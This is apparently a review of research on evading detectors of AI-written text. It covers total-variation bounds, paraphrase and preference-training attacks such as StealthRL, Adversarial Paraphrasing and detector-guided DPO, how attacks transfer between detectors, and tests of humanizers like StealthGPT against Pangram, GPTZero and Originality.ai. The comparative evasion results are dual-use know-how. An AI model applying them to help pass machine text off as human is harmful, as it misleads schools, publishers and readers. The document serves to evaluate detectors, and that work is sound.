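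The GPT-2 experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Replacing words with five labels discards most of the information a detector could use, which can lower TV but not raise it. The label sequences may therefore have become more similar while the full texts did not. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict web text, whereas developers train chatbots further to give answers that people like, so a better chatbot may not imitate human writing more closely.

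Recent results don't fit the forecast well so far, at least for unattacked text. Taken at face value, GPTZero's recent detection rate of 95.7% at a 1% false positive rate on the RAID leaderboard would mean a TV of at least about 0.95 on that benchmark. But Sadasivan and colleagues also considered attackers, who could deliberately reduce TV by training a model to imitate a particular group of writers.

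The same paper also reports attack experiments, which are separate from the theorem. Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase machine-written news text five times. On text from Llama-2-13B, an open language model, the detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 99.2% to 47.6% for a simple likelihood-based detector and from 64.8% to 52.4% for OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector. These results show that the detectors are fragile, but TV for the paraphrased text was still at least 0.51, because RoBERTa caught 52.4% of it at 1% FPR.

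#### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that people often have more than one text to judge. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read all of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, TV between a collection of human posts and a collection of machine posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the two distributions are identical. They estimate that the number of posts needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/TV², with TV measured on single posts, so halving TV means collecting about four times as many. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of about 0.6 on one post, but a detector with enough posts could still be reliable.

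A longer text can help in the same way, but with less certainty. Schnell points out that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, because the detector could ignore the addition, but that the error doesn't necessarily fall to zero. Whether it does depends on how human and machine texts differ as they get longer. The assumption of a single source can also fail, for example when a student writes some essays alone and generates others.

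Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, and this seems right. One describes what happens if the distributions move closer together, and the other describes how much evidence it takes to tell them apart while they still differ. Neither shows how large TV is for a particular school or website.

There is also no single TV value for all text. Schnell notes that a mathematician, a schoolchild and a novelist don't write from one common distribution, and that a chatbot's output changes with its version and instructions. He cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US test for graduate school applicants. They reported almost perfect separation and found no evidence of bias against non-native writers. That result doesn't carry over to every other kind of essay, and the minimum of 0.83 from the MAGE detector applies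 only to texts like those in its test.

### Two features and two attacks

An invented example shows how a weak detector can mislead a tester about which attack is more powerful. Suppose two numbers describe each text, one for word choice and one for sentence structure. Human texts are normally distributed around (0, 0) and machine texts around (1.5, 3). Each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently.

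The weak detector reads only the first number. The strong detector reads both and weights them 1.5 to 3, which is the best possible weighting for unattacked text. At 1% FPR, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, so:

TPR = Φ(d − 2.33)

Here d is the number of standard deviations by which the average machine text scores above the average human text on the detector, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. For the weak detector, d is 1.5 and the TPR is 20%. For the strong detector, d is √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.35 and the TPR is 85%.

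Attack A removes the difference in word choice and leaves sentence structure alone. Attack B halves both differences. The table shows the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate. The retrained detector uses the best weighting for each row's texts.

| Machine texts | Average | Weak | Strong | Retrained | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | (1.5, 3) | 20% | 85% | 85% | 0.91 |
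| Attack A | (0, 3) | 1% | 64% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Attack B | (0.75, 1.5) | 6% | 26% | 26% | 0.60 |

Attack A appears to defeat the weak detector completely. The detector catches 1% of machine texts and flags 1% of human ones, which is no better than chance, and changing the threshold would not help. Attack B appears slightly less effective, because the weak detector still catches 6% of machine texts. But attack B is much more effective against the strong detector, which catches only 26% of machine texts after attack B, compared with 64% after attack A.

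TV is consistent with the strong detector's results. Attack A reduces TV only from 0.91 to 0.87, because most of the difference between human and machine texts was in the feature that the weak detector didn't use. Retraining the strong detector after attack A recovers another 11 percentage points, because it was still giving weight to word choice, which now adds only noise. Retraining after attack B recovers nothing, because the two features still differ between human and machine texts in the same proportion, so the old weighting is still the best one.

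Attack B also shows that text can be hard to catch in practice without being close to indistinguishable from human text. A TV of 0.60 means that some detector can reach a gap of 60 points between TPR and FPR. The strong detector does so at an FPR of about 20%, where it catches about 80% of machine texts, but no school could accept that many false accusations. At an FPR of 1%, no detector can catch more than 26% of machine texts.

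More text helps a detector only if it measures a feature that still differs between human and machine text after the attack. Averaging the scores of n texts from one writer increases the difference between human and machine writers by a factor of √n relative to the noise. With four texts per writer, the strong detector catches 85% of the writers who used attack B, the same share it caught from single unattacked texts. The weak detector still catches 1% of the writers who used attack A, no matter how many texts the tester averages.

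Real features are neither normally distributed nor independent, and no attacker can adjust them this neatly. The example proves only that a weak detector can rank attacks incorrectly, and it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### When a low AUROC means the text is easy to spot

StealthRL's AUROC of 0.055 on Binoculars can look like the ultimate in undetectability, but it is close to the opposite. Reversing the score, so that low values count as machine-made, turns the AUROC into 0.945. The limit from Sadasivan and colleagues can then be rearranged to give a minimum for TV:

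TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)) = 1 − √0.11 ≈ 0.67

So some cutoff on the reversed score would give a gap of at least 67 points between TPR and FPR on this pool of texts. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the average error would be at most about 17%. Binoculars' AUROC of 0.705 on the unattacked texts guarantees a TV of only 0.23. The attack made machine text easier to tell from human text by this detector's score, though the score has to be read in reverse.

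StealthRL probably overshot. Its training rewarded ever lower scores from Fast-DetectGPT, which works much like Binoculars, even after the scores looked human. A text can be so unpredictable that it no longer resembles ordinary human writing. Ranganath and Ramesh also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. The average was 26.7 for the original machine texts, 24.6 after a plain paraphrase and 148.7 after StealthRL.

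The MAGE detector supports the same conclusion without any reversal. It caught only 8.9% of StealthRL's texts at 1% FPR, which alone implies a TV of at least 0.08. But its AUROC was 0.891, which implies a TV of at least 0.53.

A publisher couldn't simply reverse Binoculars' score, though. The reversed score would fail on unattacked machine text, where its AUROC would be 0.295. An AUROC also doesn't show how many texts the reversed score would catch at 1% FPR. A detector could flag texts with unusually high or low scores, but this would use up some of its allowed false positives, and an attacker who knew about such a check could aim for the middle of the human range. StealthRL's texts do evade Binoculars as people use it, but they can still be distinguished from human writing.

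### A dispute about models trained to evade detection

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) changed the model that writes the text instead of rewriting its output. They had Llama-2-7B, a small open model, write two continuations of each opening phrase, and used a detector to pick the one that looked more human. They then trained the model to favor the continuations the detector picked, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

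They repeated this with several detectors and tested each resulting model on all the detectors. The table gives AUROCs for the original model and two of the trained ones. Log probability and log rank are simple likelihood-based detectors, while DetectGPT and DetectLLM measure how a text's probability or word ranks change when it is slightly rephrased.

| Tested on | Original model | Trained against RoBERTa-large | Trained against log probability |
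|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The model trained against log probability is a real case that resembles attack A. It lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.32, but RoBERTa-large detected its text slightly better than the original model's. The model trained against RoBERTa-large was less effective against its target, but it also weakened three other detectors, though not DetectGPT or DetectLLM.

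Results on commercial detectors were just as uneven. Nicks and colleagues say that training against RoBERTa-large reduced AUROC on commercial detectors by 0.15 on average, but the four values in their table fall by an average of 0.075. Almost all of that drop comes from Originality.ai, which fell from 0.99 to 0.69. They note that it uses a similar kind of model to RoBERTa. Sapling and GPTZero rose slightly. Winston fell from 0.53 to 0.46, but an AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing, so the attack had little detection ability to reduce.

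Their best evidence comes from a test on creative writing, where the detector was strong. At a 1% false positive rate, Originality.ai caught 89% of stories by Zephyr, a small chatbot. It caught 32% after one round of training Zephyr against it, which took about two hours, and 23% after a second round. A low baseline can't explain this result, so the test shows that a small amount of training could defeat a good commercial detector of the time on a kind of text it had detected well.

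Nicks and colleagues advised against continued use of AI-text detectors and argued that robust detection "may be unsolvable in practical settings", because an attacker can train against any new detector in the same way. This argument doesn't depend on TV being small, but it does assume that attackers can get scores from each new detector and that the training will keep working. In an appendix, they discuss limiting access to detectors or returning only a yes-or-no verdict. Both would make the attack harder, but they would also make detectors less useful to honest customers.

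They also argue that longer text doesn't solve the problem. When they doubled the length, RoBERTa-large's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on text from the original model, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on text from a model trained to evade it. This is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues' result, which concerns the best possible detector. In the two-feature example, too, extra text didn't help a detector that used only the feature the attack had removed.

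#### The reply from writing style

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, asked whether this kind of training removes the signs of machine writing or only those that common detectors use. They applied the training to three open models that wrote Reddit comments, then tested the comments with StyleDetect, which uses a neural network trained to recognize when two texts have the same author, whatever their topics. StyleDetect compares the style of a new text with that of 100 known machine texts. For comparison, they built SemDetect, which uses the same 100 examples but compares meaning. The table gives AUROCs.

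| Models trained against | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were weak on these comments before any attack. Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, which is as far below chance as it had been above. The attack barely affected StyleDetect. Its AUROC of 0.96 after the attack means that the total variation distance between the human and model comments was still at least 0.72, so the trained models' comments were far from indistinguishable from human ones.

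StyleDetect had an advantage, because its 100 examples came from the same models before they were trained to evade detection. A teacher rarely knows which model a student used. SemDetect's much lower scores show that the examples alone don't explain the result, and Rivera Soto and colleagues report that StyleDetect also works with examples from other models. But the comparison uses AUROC, and the MAGE detector's results under StealthRL show that a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still catch very few AI texts at 1% FPR. Rivera Soto and colleagues also didn't use the same models or texts as Nicks and colleagues, or train against Originality.ai, so their result doesn't cast doubt on the fall from 89% to 23%. Another detector might have caught those stories, but that wouldn't help a school with access only to Originality.ai.

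Someone might still train a model to evade StyleDetect, even though the attack in the bottom row of the table failed. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), researchers used DPO to shift the writing style of language models, and the MAGE detector's TPR at 5% FPR fell from 99% to below 20%. MAGE isn't built on the same style measurements as StyleDetect, so this result is compatible with the one in the table, but it shows that training can remove stylistic signs on which a strong detector depends.

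Rivera Soto and colleagues then evaded StyleDetect themselves. An older style-imitation tool, TinyStyler, had reduced StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised Binoculars' from 0.79 to 0.92. They concluded that an attack has to both imitate a particular human writer and avoid the usual signs of machine text. Their new paraphraser takes 16 texts by a real person and rewrites machine text in that person's style. They also trained it to evade a detector built to recognize the paraphraser's output. When detectors judged one text at a time, at false positive rates of up to 1%, the paraphraser evaded all nine they tried, including three based on writing style.

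Even this didn't make the text indistinguishable from human writing. When they averaged each detector's scores over several texts from the same source, the detectors began to separate human from machine text again. Five Reddit comments were enough to detect a model trained to evade Fast-DetectGPT. Detecting the new paraphraser took about 50 comments on Reddit, the site that supplied its training data, but only about five blog texts. If single texts had matched human writing exactly, averaging over more of them would not have revealed a difference.

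Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore recommend judging a writer on many texts instead of one. Schools often keep a student's earlier essays, and websites keep a user's posts, so these texts may already be available. But the researchers did not find a detector that works when a student uses the paraphraser on a single essay.

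## What decides whether an attack carries over to another detector

Attackers often can't access the detector that will check the final text, so they usually build the attack against a different one and hope it carries over. StealthRL carried over to the MAGE detector, which wasn't used in its training, but text from the model that Nicks and colleagues trained against log probability became slightly easier for RoBERTa-large to detect. The outcome depends on what the two detectors have in common and how much the attack changes the text. An attack that has done very little can also seem to carry over if the detector it is tested on is weak.

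### Distance, slope and direction

The clearest account of transfer comes from research on images and malware, where a detector's input is a list of numbers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered an attacker who may move an input by a distance ε and moves it in whichever direction lowers the guidance detector's score fastest. If scores change in roughly straight lines over that distance, then:

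fall in the target's score ≈ ε × S × cos θ

The distance ε is how far the attack may move the input. S, the size of the target's gradient, is how steeply the target's score falls when the input moves in the direction that lowers it fastest. θ is the angle between that direction and the direction the attacker chose using the guidance detector. If the two directions are the same, cos θ is 1 and the attack lowers the target's score as much as one built against the target itself. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the score does not change. If cos θ is negative, the attack raises the score.

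The two invented detectors from the two-feature example illustrate this. The weak detector uses only word choice, and the strong one weights word choice and sentence structure in the ratio 1.5 to 3, so cos θ is 1.5 ÷ 3.35, or about 0.45. Scores are in standard deviations, so S is 1 for both detectors. Suppose the attacker moves each machine text by 1.5 standard deviations. The table gives the share of machine texts each detector catches at a 1% false positive rate (FPR).

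| Guidance detector | Caught by the weak detector | Caught by the strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20% | 85% |
| Weak | 1% | 64% |
| Strong | 7% | 32% |

The attack lowers the other detector's score by 1.5 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.67 in both directions. Yet the attack success rate (ASR) is 93% when the attack carries over to the weak detector and 36% for the strong one, mostly because the weak detector missed 80% of the texts even before the attack. The formula gives the size of the drop, but whether the score falls below the threshold also depends on where it started, which depends on the target detector's strength.

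Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target's total loss, a measure of its error, on the attacked input. This total includes any error the target made before the attack, so it has the same weakness as the plain ASR. The formula above avoids this because it measures only the increase in loss.

The formula applies in this exact form when ε is a straight-line distance, and the approximation is best for small changes or for detectors whose scores vary smoothly. A paraphrase replaces many words at once, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Testers of AI-text detectors can therefore use the formula to understand which factors matter, but they cannot calculate it. S also cannot be used to rank detectors of different types. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the model with the largest gradients was not the easiest to fool.

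An attack can also exploit accidents of the guidance detector's training. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a model's loss changed when they retrained it on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. Attacks built on models whose loss changed a lot carried over less well, probably because they exploited weaknesses specific to one training run. Attacks built on simpler models, whose loss changed less, usually carried over better. The attacker didn't need much data on the digits, where attacks built on models trained on a fifth of the available examples carried over about as well as attacks built on models trained on all of them.

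The same broad pattern appeared with Android malware. Demontis and colleagues took 1,000 malicious apps and added up to 30 features to each, such as permissions, with the detectors set to a false alarm rate of 0.5%. But random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool on digits and much more robust on malware. The digit attack changed almost every pixel a little, so it usually altered pixels that each tree used. The malware attack changed only a few features, and most trees did not rely on them.

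### What similar detectors share

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, ran a controlled test of which similarities between detectors help attacks transfer. They trained 60 detectors of fake face images, one for each combination of six network designs (backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. The pretraining taught each network either general object recognition or face recognition before it learned to spot fakes. Four of the training sets each contained one family of fakes, such as face swaps, and the fifth contained all four families.

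Mamede and colleagues then altered 2,000 fake images against each detector, using two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, and tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target for each attack. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT searches for changes that still work after the image has been shifted or rotated slightly or had some noise added. Neither attack could change any pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range, about 3%. They report all their success rates as conditional ASRs.

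To estimate the effect of each similarity, they compared pairs of detectors that matched in the other respects. The table shows how many percentage points each similarity added to the attack success rate.

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Only the broad type of network | 3.73 | 7.12 |

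All eight effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but their ranking depended on the attack. Sharing a backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while sharing pretraining or training data mattered most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone makes detectors respond similarly to small changes, and that shared data leads even different networks to rely on the same cues. They didn't measure gradients, so it is only a plausible guess that these similarities work by raising cos θ.

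A held-out text detector is therefore an easier test if it was built on the same pretrained language model as the guidance detector, or trained on the same texts. This may explain why the attack by Nicks and colleagues on RoBERTa-large also hurt Originality.ai, a similar kind of detector, much more than the other commercial detectors.

Mamede and colleagues compared transfer from detectors trained on all four families of fakes to detectors trained on one family, and the reverse. For CW-EOT, the difference was 0.81 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to +17. That interval is too wide to tell whether attacks on broadly trained detectors carry over better than attacks on narrow ones.

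### How an average can hide the danger

Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were built against. When they were built against other detectors, their mean attack success rate (ASR) was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. From these averages alone, a reader might conclude that keeping a deepfake detector secret makes it fairly safe.

Mamede and colleagues then checked whether at least one altered version of each image would have evaded the target detector. They excluded versions built on detectors that shared the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's fakes. On average, 64.48% of the images that a target had originally caught had at least one version that evaded it. The figure was 96.37% when every other detector was allowed as a source.

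Averaging transfer rates over poorly matched source detectors understates the danger, because it makes the target detector look more robust than it is. A low transfer rate is good evidence of robustness only if the attacks from at least some of the sources were likely to work on the target. Testing on a weak target causes the opposite error, making an attack look stronger than it is.

The 64.48% is an upper limit for this pool of sources. Under those exclusions, each target faced either 60 or 80 versions of every image, and the only way to find the best one is to try them on the target. Even an attack that works 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. An attacker who can query the target repeatedly may therefore get close to the upper limit, but one who has a single try and knows nothing about the target should expect a success rate nearer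 the average.

Partial knowledge of the target, such as its pretraining, would also help an attacker. With CW-EOT, the mean ASR was 27% or 33%, depending on the kind of pretraining, when source and target had the same pretraining, and 6% or 12% when they didn't. The 64.48% figure already includes many of these favourable matches, because its exclusions still allowed sources with the target's pretraining. Much of it comes from CW-EOT, which reached 62.59% alone, compared with 29.71% for AutoAttack.

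Many of the targets were also weak on the images in the test. Detectors trained on a single family of fakes had a mean AUROC of 0.931 on that family, but the attacked images came from all four families, and the mean across all 60 detectors on the full mixture was 0.753. Mamede and colleagues set each threshold to balance the two kinds of error rather than to reach a low FPR. Even conditional ASRs include images that a target barely caught. The study is strong evidence about which detectors share weaknesses, but it can't show how often a strong general detector would fail at 1% FPR.

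### Do good text detectors share one picture of human writing?

Cheng and colleagues present Adversarial Paraphrasing as a universal attack and argue that it should carry over to other detectors. A good detector has to recognize human writing well to avoid false positives, so they argue that most good detectors converge on the same model of human writing. A paraphrase that passes as human on one detector should then pass on the others.

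The test used 2,000 human-written and 2,000 machine-written texts from the MAGE collection. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that six detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate. GLTR is an early detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word.

| Guidance detector | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | RADAR | GLTR | Fast-DetectGPT | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
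| No attack | 16.3 | 18.2 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 32.3 | 76.8 |
| None (plain paraphrase) | 9.6 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 4.9 | 32.6 | 61.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 29.1 |
| RADAR | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| MAGE | 1.1 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

With RoBERTa-large as the guide, the mean relative drop in detection rate was 87.88% across these six detectors and two watermark detectors. But five of the six caught less than a third of the texts before any attack. RADAR's detection rate fell from 12.4% to 4.4%, a relative drop of 64%, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.767 to 0.768. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 32.3% to 0.3%.

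Only the MAGE column tests the claim on a strong detector built to distinguish human from machine writing, and only in the three rows where another detector guided the attack. In those rows, MAGE's detection rate fell from 76.8% to between 14.2% and 29.1%, which is good evidence that the attack carries over. Guidance from MAGE itself brought the rate 57.1 points below the rate for the plain paraphrase, and guidance from RoBERTa-large brought it 47.4 points below. An attacker using RoBERTa-large therefore got 83% of the benefit of seeing MAGE's scores without ever seeing them. The share was 73% with RADAR and 57% with RoBERTa-base. However, as in the StealthRL test, MAGE was tested on texts from its own collection.

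The two watermark detectors were also strong, catching nearly all of the unaltered watermarked texts. Plain paraphrasing reduced their detection rates to 29.5% and 60.9%, and paraphrasing guided by RoBERTa-large reduced them to 13.1% and 29.4%. Watermark detectors count certain words, and rewriting removes many of them. They don't use a model of human writing that could overlap with RoBERTa-large's.

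The evidence that the attack carries over is better than the evidence for the explanation that the paraphrases match human writing. If they had matched it, every detector's AUROC would have been close to 0.5. With RoBERTa-large as the guide, the AUROC was 0.147 on RoBERTa-large, 0.338 on Fast-DetectGPT and 0.769 on MAGE. The first two detectors tended to rate the paraphrases as more human than the human texts, while MAGE tended to rate them as less human. The value of 0.147 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.46 between the paraphrases and the human texts.

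The choice of guide also matters less than the hypothesis implies. MAGE caught far more of these texts than the other three guidance detectors, but guidance from it produced a slightly smaller mean drop (84.94%) than guidance from RoBERTa-large, which caught only 16.3% of them. Mean perplexity hardly separated the original machine texts (14.9) from the human texts (15.0) even before paraphrasing. Cheng and colleagues found that the paraphrases guided by RoBERTa-large had a mean perplexity of 14.3, which is also close to that of the human texts.

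The results better fit a weaker hypothesis, that many detectors rely on some of the same traces of machine writing. Removing those traces would then lower all of their scores. This requires only that cos θ in the formula be positive, not close to 1. It also allows for detectors that rely on other traces, such as StyleDetect, which Rivera Soto and colleagues found was almost unaffected by training against Fast-DetectGPT.

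### Reruns that are weaker than the original

Ranganath and Ramesh compared StealthRL with a simplified version of Adversarial Paraphrasing. The simplified version reduced the share of texts MAGE caught from 84.3% to 66.6%, a relative drop of 21%. In the original experiments, Adversarial Paraphrasing guided by other detectors produced relative drops of 62% to 82% on MAGE. The texts were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the simplified version was a weaker attack. Part of StealthRL's lead over Adversarial Paraphrasing may therefore come from the simplification.

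In *EASE*, Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026) reran several paraphrasing attacks, including Adversarial Paraphrasing, on text from the language model Qwen3-8B. RoBERTa-large caught 53.5% of the unaltered texts and between 58.3% and 61.5% of the paraphrased ones, so the attacks made the texts easier for it to detect. In the original experiments, it had caught at most 1.3% after Adversarial Paraphrasing, whichever detector guided the attack. The rerun attacks did work against MAGE, lowering its detection rate from 68.5% to between 35.3% and 40.0%.

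Either these attacks depend heavily on the text they rewrite, or the reruns differed from the originals in a way that affected the results. A tester can narrow this down by first running the attack on the detector that guided it. If the attack fails there too, its failure on other detectors is little evidence about whether it transfers.

### When a weak target looks like transfer

In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small rewriting models to evade particular detectors. In one experiment, the attacker's data and the target detector's training data came from different collections. The evasion rate usually went up, although one would expect this mismatch to make the attack less effective. Meng and colleagues suggest that the detectors performed poorly on text unlike their training data. If so, the detectors would have missed some of the texts even without the attack, and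 the higher rate doesn't mean that the attack carried over better.

They also created a mismatch on the attacker's side by training the rewriting model on texts unlike the ones it would later disguise. This time the evasion rate fell. It stayed above half its original level as long as some of the training texts were of the same kind as those to be disguised, and dropped sharply when none were. This is a cleaner test of how well the attack generalizes, because the kind of text given to the detector stayed the same throughout.

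An attack can also affect many detectors without using a guidance detector. Zhou and colleagues built an attack that makes a language model's word choices less predictable as it writes. They tested it on three models and eight likelihood-based detectors. The table gives the percentage of texts that three of those detectors caught at 1% FPR, before and after the attack.

| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
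|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 97.5 → 69.0 | 95.5 → 37.5 | 36.5 → 0.0 |
| LRR | 74.5 → 53.0 | 80.5 → 51.5 | 48.5 → 36.5 |
| Likelihood | 48.5 → 8.0 | 64.0 → 4.5 | 8.0 → 0.0 |

Binoculars was about equally strong on unaltered text from Qwen and Llama, but the attack lowered its detection rate by 28.5 points on one and 58 on the other. On Llama's text, LRR started well below Binoculars and finished above it. A high detection rate on unaltered text therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will withstand the attack, but a test is still uninformative when that rate is low. On Ministral's text, six of the eight detectors caught at most 8.5% before the attack, so the fall in the mean from 14.1% to 4.6% is little evidence of how powerful the attack was.

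Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) retrained some of the weak detectors before building their attacks, because several published detectors did badly on unaltered images. One had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, which rose to 0.99 after retraining on images from the same collection. The team then optimized each alteration against seven detectors at once. Their benchmark of altered images is called RAID but is unrelated to the text benchmark of the same name by Dugan and colleagues.

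Eddoubi and colleagues found that the altered images lowered the performance of every detector they tested outside that group of seven. High accuracy on unaltered images did not imply robustness, since detectors that did very well on them were also susceptible when attacked directly. They say the benchmark can show that a detector is fragile but not that it is robust, because an attack designed for that detector might still work.

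Transfer can be uneven across a group of detectors. In a 2023 malware test of URET, a toolkit for building evasion attacks, the mean detection rate across engines fell from 82% to 58%. The lowest rate for any engine fell from 50% to 6%, while the highest stayed near 90%. Without each engine's own rates before and after the attack, we can't tell whether the weak engines got much worse while the strong ones stayed about the same. The engine at 6% may not be the one that started at 50%, and the best engine after the attack may not have been the best before it.

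### How much the attack may change

The remaining term in the formula is ε, the maximum distance the attack may move the input. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how much it can affect a measured transfer rate in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They tested image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, rather than detectors of fakes. Researchers commonly let such attacks change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range and count any wrong answer as a success. Under these rules, the best attack built on ResNet-50, a standard network, had a mean success rate of 71.9% on three other classifiers. With a limit of 4/255, the best attack reached 14.3%.

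That attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time on ResNet-50 itself under the tighter limit. Wang and colleagues used only images that all the classifiers had identified correctly, so earlier mistakes can't explain the difference. Their explanation is that a large change can damage a picture enough to confuse many classifiers, even if those classifiers share no particular weakness. When they kept the larger limit but required the attack to produce one specific wrong answer, the best mean success rate was 11.7%.

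The image benchmark from Eddoubi and colleagues allows pixel changes of up to 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, so general damage to the images may account for some of its effect. Text has no equivalent limit, but StealthRL made its texts far less predictable than the originals, so some of its success on MAGE may likewise come from the size of the changes rather than from a weakness that MAGE shares with the guidance detectors.

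The choice of source mattered just as much in these tests. Under the looser rules, a simple attack had a mean success rate of 6.2% when built on ResNet-50 and 78.5% when built on a different network trained to resist attacks. A shared backbone did not ensure transfer either. At the 4/255 limit, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time in either direction between an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to resist attacks. All the detectors in the deepfake study had ordinary training, so this result doesn't contradict the backbone effect found there, but it does suggest that the effect depends on how the networks are trained.

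Wang and colleagues also found that defences built for the same purpose can share weaknesses. They tested purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier, and used the same classifier with each one. Attacks built on one purifier had a mean success rate of 80.4% on the others, even at the 4/255 limit. This resembles the idea that good text detectors converge, but they deliberately excluded detection from the study and did not expect it to lead to transfer in the same way.

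## How commercial detectors hold up against evasion

Researchers have tested most of the attacks described so far on free detectors that they can run on their own computers. Many institutions pay for commercial detectors instead. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the newsletter platform Substack has a partnership with Pangram and that NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, has made a deal with the company. The best commercial detectors catch nearly all English text that a model wrote from scratch, so when they miss altered text, poor detection of unaltered text is rarely the reason. Pangram misses from about 1% to more than 96% of altered text, depending on the method of evasion.

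### One humanizer, four detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero alongside the smaller version of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching one of similar length. Jabarian and Imas then ran all the AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, and scored them again.

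For each genre, they gave each detector the threshold that produced the widest gap between its TPR and its FPR. The table averages the results over the six genres and, for AI text, also over the four models.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| GPTZero | 0.9% | 1.9% | 56.8% |
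| RoBERTa | 57.9% | 16.4% | 50.3% |

StealthGPT would appear to hide half of all AI text if tested only on RoBERTa, but almost none if tested only on Pangram. The difference is even larger on news articles by GPT-4.1, where RoBERTa's miss rate rose from 14% to 94% and Pangram's rose from 0% to 2%. But RoBERTa could barely distinguish those articles from human ones even before the attack, when it flagged 86% of the AI articles and about 78% of the human ones.

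GPTZero's results are much better evidence that StealthGPT works, because GPTZero caught about 98% of the unaltered AI text with few false alarms but missed more than half of the humanized text. So StealthGPT is effective against one good commercial detector and nearly useless against another. Testing it on only one of them would mislead a school that uses the other.

Jabarian and Imas don't state which thresholds they used for the humanized text. The thresholds probably weren't the usual 0.5, because Originality.ai missed 37% of the unaltered Claude Opus 4 text at 0.5 but less than 5% of the humanized versions in every genre. If Jabarian and Imas fitted new thresholds to the humanized text, the detectors' false positive rates may have changed too.

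The fitted thresholds also make the detectors look better than they would in practice. Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and no school could know these values in advance. Fitting mattered little for Pangram, which at the default threshold of 0.5 flagged no human passages and missed at most 2.7% of any model's text, but it mattered much more for Originality.ai. A miss rate at a default threshold can also mislead. At 0.5, RoBERTa missed less than 2% of AI text, a lower rate than Originality.ai's, but it flagged 95% of human text.

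#### Shorter passages

All three commercial detectors made more mistakes on short passages. Pangram made no errors on novels or résumés, even after StealthGPT rewrote the AI versions. On Amazon reviews, which average about 80 words, it missed at most 0.5% of any model's unaltered text and up to 5% of the humanized text. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of human Amazon reviews as AI and missed up to 7% of unaltered AI restaurant reviews.

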